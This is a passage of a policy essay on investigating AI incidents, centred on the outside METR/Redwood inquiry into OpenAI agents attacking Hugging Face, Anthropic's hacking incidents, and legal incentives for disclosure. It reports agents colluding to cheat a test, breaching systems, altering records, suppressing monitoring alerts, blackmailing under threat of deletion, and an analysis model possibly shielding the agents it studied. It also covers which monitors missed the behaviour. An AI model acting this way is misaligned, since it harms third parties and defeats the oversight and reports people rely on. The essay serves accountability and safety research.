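| Scope | Which models took part, under what conditions, and with which safeguards active? | Full transcripts or test environments; staff interviews |
| Scope | How did the agents' reasoning develop? Did they deceive people or collude? | Full transcripts |
| Scope | Would they have done something worse in other circumstances? | Ability to run every model involved |
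| Root cause | Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour, and did it appear suddenly? | Searches of the training data with AI classifiers; staff interviews |
| Root cause | Which parts of the training produced it? | Ablations, which remove part of the training data and measure the effect |
| Root cause | Would the planned countermeasures reliably address the cause? | Ability to run the models; staff interviews |

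METR treats ablations as an extra for especially thorough investigations. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. For the Hugging Face case, its investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, according to an extract from their report republished by beSpacific (2026). METR's later agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

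### Testing explanations

The most important distinction is between a mistake, where the model caused harm without realising it, and misalignment, where it knowingly violated its user's intent. If an agent deletes a monitoring program because it wrongly thinks this will speed up the system, a filter that asks for human approval before deletions should be enough. If the agent meant to escape monitoring, it will probably look for a way around the filter.

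The same behaviour can result from misalignment or from something more benign. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten cases in which alarming behaviour had a more benign cause than it first appeared to. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in a test when faced with deletion, which looked like self-preservation. When researchers removed an instruction telling the model to consider what the situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, the blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%.

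*Model Incrimination*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, turns this approach into a two-step method. Investigators read the model's written reasoning for possible explanations, then change the environment to see whether each explanation predicts what the model does. For example, the model Kimi K2 Thinking sometimes took a forbidden shortcut instead of fixing a long list of coding errors. If it was avoiding effort, a shorter list should have led to fewer shortcuts, and it did. Investigators cannot check an explanation against a known true reason for the model's action, so the paper's standard of evidence is agreement among independent experiments.

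Anthropic's incidents show why the second step is necessary. In July the company said its models had attacked real targets, apparently because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. The models' written reasoning supported this explanation. By September Anthropic had tested it on Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions.

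The researchers then edited the transcript just before the model committed to a harmful plan and let the model continue. When they added stronger signs that the target was real, the share of continuations in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside its test environment in about 45% of continuations either way. It abandoned the original route only when the researchers edited the transcript to state outright that the target was on the live internet. Anthropic conceded that it should not have relied on the model's own account to make such strong claims about what the model believed.

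This is good evidence that the stated belief did not control the behaviour, but weaker evidence about what did. Anthropic's diagnosis of "biased reasoning" and recklessness describes the pattern well but does not explain where it came from.

### Reruns

Model outputs are partly random, so the same agent may behave differently each time it is given the same task. One of Anthropic's research models stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When researchers reran the model from that point, it stopped in only about 5.5% of the reruns, so its original good behaviour may have been due to chance.

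How many reruns do investigators need? If a behaviour appears with probability p in each run, the chance that it never appears in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, they need this to be no more than 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Probability per run | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the behaviour doesn't appear in 299 reruns, investigators can be fairly confident that its rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero. Even a low rate matters because developers run agents in large numbers. If 1,200 agents each have an independent 0.1% chance of misbehaving, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will, yet 299 reruns would miss the behaviour about three times out of four. Agents that exchange messages aren't independent, so the real risk could be much higher or lower.

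Doing the full number of reruns takes a lot of agent time when the task is long. Each run in Anthropic's incidents took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so 299 complete reruns would take at least 2,990 hours. Investigators can avoid most of this by restarting from a point shortly before the harmful action, as Anthropic did, but this shows only how often the agent misbehaves after reaching that point, not how often it gets there.

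Investigators also need access to the model to rerun an incident. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of it, so METR and Redwood could not query it. Investigators without the model can still read transcripts, interview staff and search training records, but they can't rerun the agent, ask it follow-up questions, edit its transcript to test an explanation or examine its internal activity. A related model is a poor substitute because it can behave very differently. Anthropic ran each of several models 150 times in a simulated version of its incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33%. An encrypted model presumably still exists, so a developer could let investigators run it under supervision on a secure machine.

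The conditions that led to the incident may also be lost. In the insurance example, the insurer may have redesigned its form or blocked the sender, and nobody should submit hundreds of false claims as a test. Researchers can have another AI model imitate the website's responses, but the model being tested may act differently if it concludes that the website is fake. When Anthropic's newer models acted harmfully in simulated tests, they did so only after correctly concluding that the environment was fake. Anthropic is cautious about extending these results to real systems.

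### Root causes in training

Configuration errors are comparatively easy to establish, because someone can find the wrong setting and correct it. Claims about how training caused a behavior are much weaker. Anthropic had full access to its models, data and staff, and still found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

It investigated in three ways, all of which outsiders could use under METR's proposal. One was to search the training records with AI classifiers. It found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes of reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts), the model had excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that its surroundings were simulated. Investigators would need about 12,000 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing something that rare even once, so searching existing records is far more practical. The behaviour became less common as training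 went on, which is evidence against the training having rewarded it.

Anthropic also compared the released model with a version that shared the first part of its training but then received more exercises in respecting boundaries, such as impossible tasks that rewarded only giving up. On a scale from 1 to 10, biased reasoning averaged about 2.8 in that version and 4.1 in the released model. This comparison is close to an ablation, and it is the best causal evidence in the assessment. It shows that the extra exercises reduce the behaviour, but not that leaving them out created it, because the shared starting version had scored even worse, at about 5.2.

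Finally, Anthropic tried to produce the behaviour by simulating a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of its production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to exploit flaws in its tasks for reward did so in 38% of runs. Such training can therefore lead to an attack of this kind, but only OpenAI's training records could help establish whether it did so at OpenAI.

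Causes can also interact. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company suspected several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Removing them one at a time might have revealed little, and testing every combination means training many versions of the model, since ten changes have 1,024 combinations. Outside investigators will rarely get that much computing power, so they should distinguish in their reports between causes they have tested and causes they only find plausible.

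### Checking the fix

Investigators should test a proposed fix against the incident and variations on it. Anthropic replayed its incident transcripts through several monitoring systems. New monitors that halt an agent in real time caught the behaviour reliably, but an existing one that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the worst of the incidents. Without the replay, Anthropic might have counted that monitor as a second layer of protection.

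Passing a replay is weak evidence that a fix works, since developers can tune the fix to the exact case that failed. In the insurance example, an agent given the corrected address would pass every rerun of the original test but might still submit a live booking form later. Investigators should test the fix on different websites, tasks and types of form, and check that it removes the cause they identified. If the cause was B3, a new approval step may prevent the harm but leave the agent just as likely to attempt the harmful action.

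### What a government evaluator could add

A government evaluator with access to several companies' models could run the insurance test on each model. If every agent confuses the two websites, the likely cause is the test itself or some common training practice. If only one does, investigators would look at its developer's training. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, similarly argues in Scientific American that similar behaviour at several developers suggests a stubborn problem rather than one company's quirk.

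Such comparisons are possible. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Government evaluators also have some of the necessary skills. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes tests of three Claude models, one of them pre-release. The companies would have to agree on common conditions, though, because a difference in scaffolding or safeguards could easily be mistaken for a difference between models.

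A government may also hold classified knowledge of threats. A developer that finds malicious instructions in its agent's inputs may not know who wrote them, while an intelligence agency might recognise a known group's methods or servers. That could change the explanation from an agent misbehaving unprompted to somebody manipulating it. The developer might then have to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it, so the evaluator should at least disclose how confident it is and which of the developer's records support the finding.

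## The outside investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The day after METR published its July proposal, it reached an agreement with OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The case is a good test of what outsiders can learn when a company cooperates voluntarily. The investigators learned a great deal about what the agents did, but much less about how OpenAI had come to train a model that behaved this way or why its staff had not stopped it earlier, because the agreement left those questions out.

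### The terms

Wijk and colleagues were a team of three, two from METR and one from Redwood Research who worked under contract to METR. They planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free API credits (prepaid use of OpenAI's models) and spent roughly $400,000 of them on the analysis.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that a model first gained administrator access to an internal system on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The investigators' own evidence supported the end date, but their remit did not include checking OpenAI's claim about the start date. Nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later.

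The agreement covered seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend any of them for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did separate copies of the models work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

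Questions 1 to 6 closely resemble ones in METR's July proposal. OpenAI asked for the last question on the list. It is a fair question, but it is also the most likely to produce an answer that helps the company, since a finding that the test was badly designed would make the incident look like a freak event. OpenAI later described the attack in its own report as "an outlier scenario".

The investigators could publish the general scope and terms of the arrangement. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information, and the two sides tried to agree on wording to describe each gap. Wijk and colleagues state on the first page that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can't check this. The private version contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so the investigators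 had to paraphrase others. OpenAI also gave other feedback, and the investigators edited the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

### Three visits

The agents had communicated through an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems. When the investigators arrived on the evening of 29 July, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts it had selected and a partial reconstruction of the board with about 150,000 entries. They asked for more, and OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and then, late on the last day, all 1.2 million entries from the main board. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

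On 3 August, the outside investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for broader datasets. They also offered to proceed with the data they already had if they could clearly describe the gaps. OpenAI chose this faster option, saying that the broader datasets would take substantial time to collect, and invited the investigators to follow up with questions about how it had assembled the existing ones.

During that visit they measured how much of the activity was missing from the transcripts. They took 100 random messages from the board, of which 15 concerned the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They found the writers of three of the 15. This suggests the transcripts covered about a fifth of the relevant activity, though the sample was small and the 95% confidence interval ran from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the exercise with around 300 messages about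 the attack and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the team back a third time.

In mid-August OpenAI supplied 1,196 more transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for agents that had used the board. This brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators drew a new sample of 100 messages, traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, and found a likely author for six more. They estimate that their transcripts captured a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

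| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators knew afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Too little for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | How agents reasoned about ethical limits and what kinds of messages they exchanged, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The order of events, which agents wrote and read which messages, and that agents had altered some records |

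During the final visit, the investigators also learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was the name of an agent, usually one that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others. They had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. A report based on the two days first planned would probably have missed the most important coordinator.

OpenAI deserves credit for the return visits, which it could have refused. But the investigators had also estimated in their draft how much evidence was missing, which gave OpenAI a good reason to fill the gap. Other investigators without legal powers could do the same. A published estimate that outsiders have seen less than a third of the relevant activity would look bad for a company, and is harder to ignore than a vague complaint about limited access.

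The investigators could request datasets but could not directly search OpenAI's systems or query the internal research model behind most of the attack. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct the times with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore estimated them from moments when an agent learned the time, for example from a web server's response. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. OpenAI did retrieve exact times for 20 actions as a check, so a longer investigation might have obtained many more.

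### An OpenAI model as research assistant

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text that a model processes). Three people could not read 1,300 of them in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages. Sol was also one of the two models in the attack and accounted for about 5% of the agents involved.

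Wijk and colleagues consider this a serious limitation. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The team checked what they could by hand, but messages and reasoning were hard to interpret out of context, and the analysis agents' reports were also hard to interpret. They expect that other errors remain.

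Sol was also too lenient toward the agents it was studying. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent did not make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another agent to review the case, it suggested that the original account might have been too harsh, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission. Since Sol chose most of the passages that the humans read, this bias could have affected their whole impression of the incident.

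The investigators could not rule out deliberate deception either. Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted, and reading about that cooperation might have made it more inclined to protect those agents. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had. This is the most worrying problem for future cases, because the method is least reliable when the models are colluding.

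The human investigators also had too little time to read what the agents produced. They ran 12 automated searches of the full dataset, each for a particular kind of behaviour, but didn't have time to read or use much of the analysis from three of them, including one for attempts to evade security checks.

But without AI help, the investigators could not have completed comparable work in six days. Using a model from another developer would reduce the risk of collusion, though perhaps not of ordinary mistakes. OpenAI might not want a competitor's service to process its models' private reasoning, but investigators could run an openly available model, as Hugging Face had done on its own, on a secure machine at OpenAI. This would also make them less dependent on OpenAI, which had to provide access to Sol without its cybersecurity safeguards because the safeguards interfered with the analysis.

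### What they found

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on the internal research model. Of the 533 agents active on the board in the hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Wijk and colleagues write that the agents realised the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help other agents cheat on the test. A search for agents that tried to warn a human found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

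The test did contribute. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into by the method the test requires, which gave many agents a reason to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI's figures support this. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, but those made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

### What the seven questions left out

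Several topics from METR's own July proposal were out of scope, as were some that any accident investigator would want to cover:

- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it;
- whether it belonged to a wider pattern of similar incidents;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how far the security breach extended;
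- OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes.

The agreement also excluded both the message boards that agents had used during training since May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Of the kinds of access METR had asked for in July, the investigators got transcripts and interviews, but not the main model or the training data.

The most serious omission may be the decisions of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI reports that on 27 June a security alert led its responders to a hacking test in which agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline, made some repairs, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of those tests.

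All of these dates fall within the period OpenAI set. But the seven questions concern the models, their instructions and the test, so the investigators had no mandate to ask why the staff let the tests continue or who approved their resumption. If OpenAI had waited until it understood what the agents had been doing, the July attack would probably not have happened. That makes the decision to resume a root cause on the usual definition. OpenAI explains only that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' communication.

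### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI's technical report is fairly candid and covers much of what the outside investigation could not. OpenAI reviewed past training runs and found that cheating had become more common over the runs that contributed to the incident, and that in some cases the training had rewarded it. During one run, serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply, although the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level. OpenAI's explanation is that training its models to collaborate through an official tool also taught them to collaborate through unofficial channels. One researcher suggested a similar explanation to the METR team, who could not pursue it because it was out of scope.

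These admissions are more credible because they reflect badly on OpenAI. Still, a behaviour that becomes more common during training could have several causes, and the report includes no ablation of the collaboration training.

OpenAI's claims about its fixes need more caution. According to OpenAI, the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also reports, from experiments it calls preliminary, that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that customers get. OpenAI ran these tests itself, after it knew what the attack looked like, and has a commercial interest in showing that its products are safer than its research models. The METR team's job did not include checking the planned fixes.

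The two reports also disagree about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes agents that tried to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked, because they could already produce the answers but expected the scorer to reject them. A company that accepts OpenAI's version might focus on hiding the answers to prevent similar incidents, which would have done little to stop agents that already had them.

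The two reports also differ about the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered small parts of at least 96 of the transcripts, whereas OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if they refer to different records, but neither report explains the discrepancy. OpenAI had read the investigators' drafts and used their work, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before both were published on 26 August. If they had also seen a draft of it, the discrepancy might have been resolved.

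OpenAI left out some basic evidence. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents and did not respond when Fortune asked about it. The METR team partly filled this gap by reporting that OpenAI instructed the agents to use only one specified weakness in each target and warned them that other methods would fail. Forlini also found OpenAI's account less technical than the one Hugging Face published on 29 July, which included code and evidence from its systems.

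### CrowdStrike and the absence of government

OpenAI also had CrowdStrike validate its key findings and help identify improvements. CrowdStrike was presumably better placed than METR to judge how far the agents had got into OpenAI's network. But OpenAI does not say which findings CrowdStrike validated or mention any disagreement. It also lists CrowdStrike among the experts retained to assist its outside lawyers, so CrowdStrike was helping a client that faced possible legal claims. CrowdStrike's work may have been valuable to OpenAI, but it gives the public little to check, whereas METR and Redwood published their terms, methods and doubts under their own names.

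OpenAI does not list any government body among the participants. It names outside lawyers, CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood, Hugging Face and JFrog (whose software the agents had exploited), along with its own internal safety committees. The METR team had three members. Judging by OpenAI's report, no government body contributed evidence or analysis, so this was not a review shared between developers and government, though officials may have received briefings that neither side mentioned.

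On 10 August, between the METR team's second and third visits, California's emergency office gave its view of the attack. An official working with the team could have reconsidered that view within a week, once the altered records were discovered.

### How independent was it?

The investigators' own disclosures give reasons to doubt the investigation. The company under examination set the dates, had to agree to the questions, selected the first batch of evidence, supplied the model that analysed it, and could redact the results. It will also decide whether to invite METR again, and the investigators admit they had this in mind while drafting. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for its work. But AI companies give it access and tokens, which it uses for research and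 engineering as well as evaluations.

A company can also benefit from such an investigation regardless of the findings, because it can point to outside scrutiny while keeping the most awkward questions, about its training methods and managers, internal. On this view, METR should have insisted on a wider scope or declined the invitation, and companies should have to accept investigators they do not choose when an incident is serious enough.

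The investigators, by contrast, told Fortune that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". In their report, they cite the unredacted transcripts, the helpfulness of OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI's decision to bring in outsiders while it was still investigating. If they had refused to take part, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of why its agents attacked, and that account was probably wrong about what the agents were trying to do.

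The results are good evidence that the investigators reached their own conclusions. They contradicted OpenAI on the agents' motive, reported that agents had tampered with records, and described the weaknesses of their own work in enough detail for critics to use against them. But they were not allowed to investigate some questions. Other companies would do well to copy the access to transcripts and the return visits. If they also copy the limits on scope, outsiders will keep producing careful accounts of what agents did, but companies will still assess their own responsibility for it.

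### METR's agreement with Anthropic

METR got broader terms from Anthropic. On 9 September, when Anthropic disclosed its fourth hacking incident, it announced that METR would investigate all four. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, METR has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. This access removes one of the main restrictions in the OpenAI case and lets METR look for similar behaviour that nobody has yet classed as an incident. The initial term of eight weeks also gives humans far more time to read the evidence.

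On 5 November, METR published a report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the report is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents. The report therefore contains no findings about what caused them.

METR's review of Anthropic shows what can happen to a report when investigators have deeper access. METR worked with internal data for about 11 weeks, and Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that it had "complete independence to form their own conclusions", as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported. METR concluded that one of Anthropic's public risk reports understated how fast the company's progress was accelerating. But Anthropic redacted a great deal, including some of the findings that most informed METR's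 conclusions about risk, according to a METR statement quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up.

Incident investigations will face the same difficulty as they get closer to root causes. Investigators can't explain how training produced an agent's behaviour without discussing the training, which reveals more about how a company builds its models than a description of what the agent did. OpenAI had already redacted some context about how it trained and used the research model, even though the investigation didn't cover causes in training. A more thorough investigation could therefore leave the public able to verify less, unless someone other than the company and the reviewers it invites can read the full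 report.

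## Why companies disclose or withhold, and the legal protections on offer

A company that opens its full records to outsiders takes a legal and commercial risk. Whether it does so voluntarily depends on how that risk compares with the risk of withholding the records.

### The developer's choice

Let R be what it costs a developer to report an incident, including legal fees, penalties and bad publicity. Let S be the developer's own benefit from sharing, such as outside help in finding the cause. A developer that conceals the incident pays nothing unless somebody exposes it, which happens with probability q and costs C. Reporting then costs R − S, while concealment costs qC on average, so reporting pays when

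R − S < qC, or equivalently q > (R − S) / C.

The values in this table are invented, but they show what each kind of policy does.

| Situation | R | S | C | Reporting pays if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 40 | 5 | 100 | 0.35 |
| A legal protection halves the cost of reporting | 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.15 |
| Officials give the developer more useful help | 40 | 15 | 100 | 0.25 |
| Concealment becomes twice as costly | 40 | 5 | 200 | 0.175 |

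A protection loses much of its effect if it also makes exposure less damaging to the company. Suppose a company can claim the protection even after a journalist has revealed the incident, so that C falls to 50 when R falls to 20. The threshold is then 0.30, almost the same as it was without the protection. A protection should therefore apply only to companies that come forward before someone else exposes them.

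In the Hugging Face case, q was close to 1 because the victim had already published its disclosure and held records that pointed to OpenAI. With the starting values for S and C, OpenAI would have been better off coming forward even if R had been 100. OpenAI's admission is therefore weak evidence of how a developer would treat an incident that left no trace on anyone else's systems. Anthropic's decision to search its own transcripts and publish what it found is better evidence, although the July attack had presumably made exposure more likely for every developer.

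The model omits several things. Some managers obey a legal duty to report without working out the odds, and for the rest the penalty for breaking it adds to C. Employees who think the public should know about a danger may push for disclosure or go to the authorities themselves. A report may help competitors avoid the same failure, which is good for the public but gives the company a reason to withhold it. Companies also deal with the same officials repeatedly, so getting caught concealing one event makes their later assurances less credible. Disclosure is rarely all or nothing, because a company can describe one event at length and say little about others.

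### What the inquiries of 2026 added to the cost

About two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a coalition of 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records (Knowles, *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records*, 4 August 2026). The coalition also demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the attack until it could show it was able to run them responsibly, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

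Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI on 24 August to find out whether it had broken the state's consumer-protection laws. The state asked for safety protocols, records of model behaviour and an account of the damage, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that it would share a technical report with the relevant authorities once its review was complete. It published the report two days later, so it finished its account of what had gone wrong while at least one state was already investigating the same events for legal violations.

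Publication drew more questions from Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management. On 9 September he sent OpenAI 16 detailed questions, due by 1 October, Reuters reported. He called the decision to continue testing after earlier signs of trouble "reckless" and complained that OpenAI had redacted important details. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reported that he also wanted internal communications and objected that the outside investigators had seen too little. Hawley's letter therefore adds to the political risk of both disclosing and redacting. It also gives outside investigators a reason to describe the limits of their access, since a senator may then ask the company about them.

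The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, opened a wider investigation of AI companies over the summer. The investigation concerns unfair or deceptive acts and could lead to civil penalties, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. It also plans to subpoena other organisations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. If these organisations include outside evaluators, a developer will have to assume that anything it shows an evaluator in confidence may reach the FTC.

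California's suit of 16 November is the most direct example of disclosures being used against the company that made them. The complaint relies on more than 80 loss-of-control incidents that OpenAI allegedly reported to the attorney general. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on any of the claims. The complaint also cites two documents that OpenAI published in the autumn, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In one, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. The other found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Other developers and safety researchers need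 findings like these.

California, however, alleges that OpenAI withheld too much. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations, and that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

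The fines may be a small part of R. California wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the fines would total $400,000, though it could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates, which could cost far more. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, so its lawyers have to consider how an admission about agents might affect those cases too.

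Still, these inquiries exaggerate what OpenAI lost by being open about the July incident. Once Hugging Face had announced the break-in, officials would probably have investigated whoever turned out to be responsible. Most of the losses therefore belong in C as well as R, so they do little to explain a choice between reporting and concealment. They matter more for incidents that nobody outside the company would have discovered. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, Buie-Moltz reports that Timothy Laseter of the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business fears companies will hide such problems if they expect reports to lead automatically to punishment or shutdowns. His colleague Chris Parker compares the situation to product recalls, where companies often know of defects that customers and regulators cannot see. He thinks such systems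 need incentives to disclose and credible consequences for companies that fail to act, which in the model means a lower R and a higher C.

### Confidentiality and limits on use

The simplest protection is an exemption from public-records law. California's SB 53 gives incident reports this exemption, so a journalist or competitor cannot get one by requesting it from the state. But officials can still read the report, and SB 53 does not bar the attorney general from using it. The exemption also does not prevent a court from ordering the company to produce its own copy in a lawsuit.

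A company gets more protection from a limit on how its report can be used. The closest American model is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which covers operators of services such as power and water. When an operator reports a cyberattack to the federal cybersecurity agency under the act, federal and state authorities generally may not base enforcement on information they obtained solely from that report. Private plaintiffs cannot demand the report or its drafts, or use them as evidence. They can still demand records the operator did not create solely for the report, such as server logs.

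The limit on use covers only information obtained "solely" through a company's report, so an attorney general who learns the same facts from a victim, a newspaper or a subpoena may use them. This is sensible, because a company could otherwise immunise itself by reporting everything it feared might be used against it. But it also means that the limit protects companies least in the most conspicuous cases, where officials have many other sources.

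### Safe harbours, and the authorities they do not bind

GovAI wants governments to pilot safe harbours, but their value would depend on their conditions. A reasonable safe harbour would require a prompt and complete report, exclude deliberate or reckless conduct, and lapse if the company failed to fix the problem.

In the United States, the main difficulty is that many authorities can act against a developer. Suppose the 40 units of R consist of 10 for the regulator's penalties, 15 for inquiries and suits by other officials, and 15 for private claims and bad publicity. If only the regulator offers a safe harbour, R falls to 30 and the threshold for q falls only from 0.35 to 0.25. A developer that reported to a federal agency under a safe harbour could still face action by any of the 50 state attorneys general. Even within California, the attorney general sued under other laws over an attack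 that the Office of Emergency Services had judged to be below the reporting threshold.

Congress could make a safe harbour binding on the states, but this would take away a power that some states have just used. No statute would stop senators from asking awkward questions or customers from leaving. A safe harbour is therefore unlikely to bring R close to zero.

### The bargain in aviation

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is the model people most often propose for voluntary AI reporting. A pilot who makes a mistake can describe it in confidence to NASA, which runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes identifying details before it shares the lessons, and the FAA may not use the report for enforcement unless it concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA can still record a violation it learns of in another way, but it generally waives the fine or licence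 suspension if the pilot reported within ten days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, accidents, crimes or a pilot's lack of competence, nor does it apply to pilots the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

The system has collected more than two million reports since 1975, according to Wei and Heim. They attribute this partly to NASA having no regulatory power over airlines and partly to the FAA involving the industry early in the design. But parts of the arrangement would be hard to copy.

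The waiver protects an individual's licence, whereas in AI the penalties and lawsuits fall mainly on the company. Anonymity would also be much weaker in AI, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, while thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft. A description of a test with more than a thousand agents would immediately identify the developer. Because the waiver excludes accidents, an exact copy would not have covered the July attack. It would suit near misses much better, such as an attempt that the developer's own controls blocked.

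The American railways adopted a close copy, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective, which suggests that a low R is not enough if S is also low. Wei and Heim add that labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, while AI companies have almost no unions. They also say that competition between developers may discourage sharing.

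There is some evidence that protection from lawsuits encourages reporting. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if plaintiffs could not obtain the reports. However, these are individuals' predictions of their own behavior, and a company with outside counsel and shareholders may weigh the decision differently.

Aviation offers another model for serious accidents. Federal law bars litigants from using a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report in a lawsuit for damages arising from the accident, but the board's regulations let them use its investigators' factual reports. A bereaved family can therefore rely on the measurements and recorded data, but it needs its own experts to prove who was at fault because it cannot show the jury the board's conclusion.

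This bar helps investigators because it lets companies discuss causes without supplying arguments to plaintiffs. But it applies only to suits for damages. California's case against OpenAI seeks an injunction, civil penalties and surrender of profits, so a similar rule for AI would probably not have kept a joint report out of that case.

### Privilege over forensic reports

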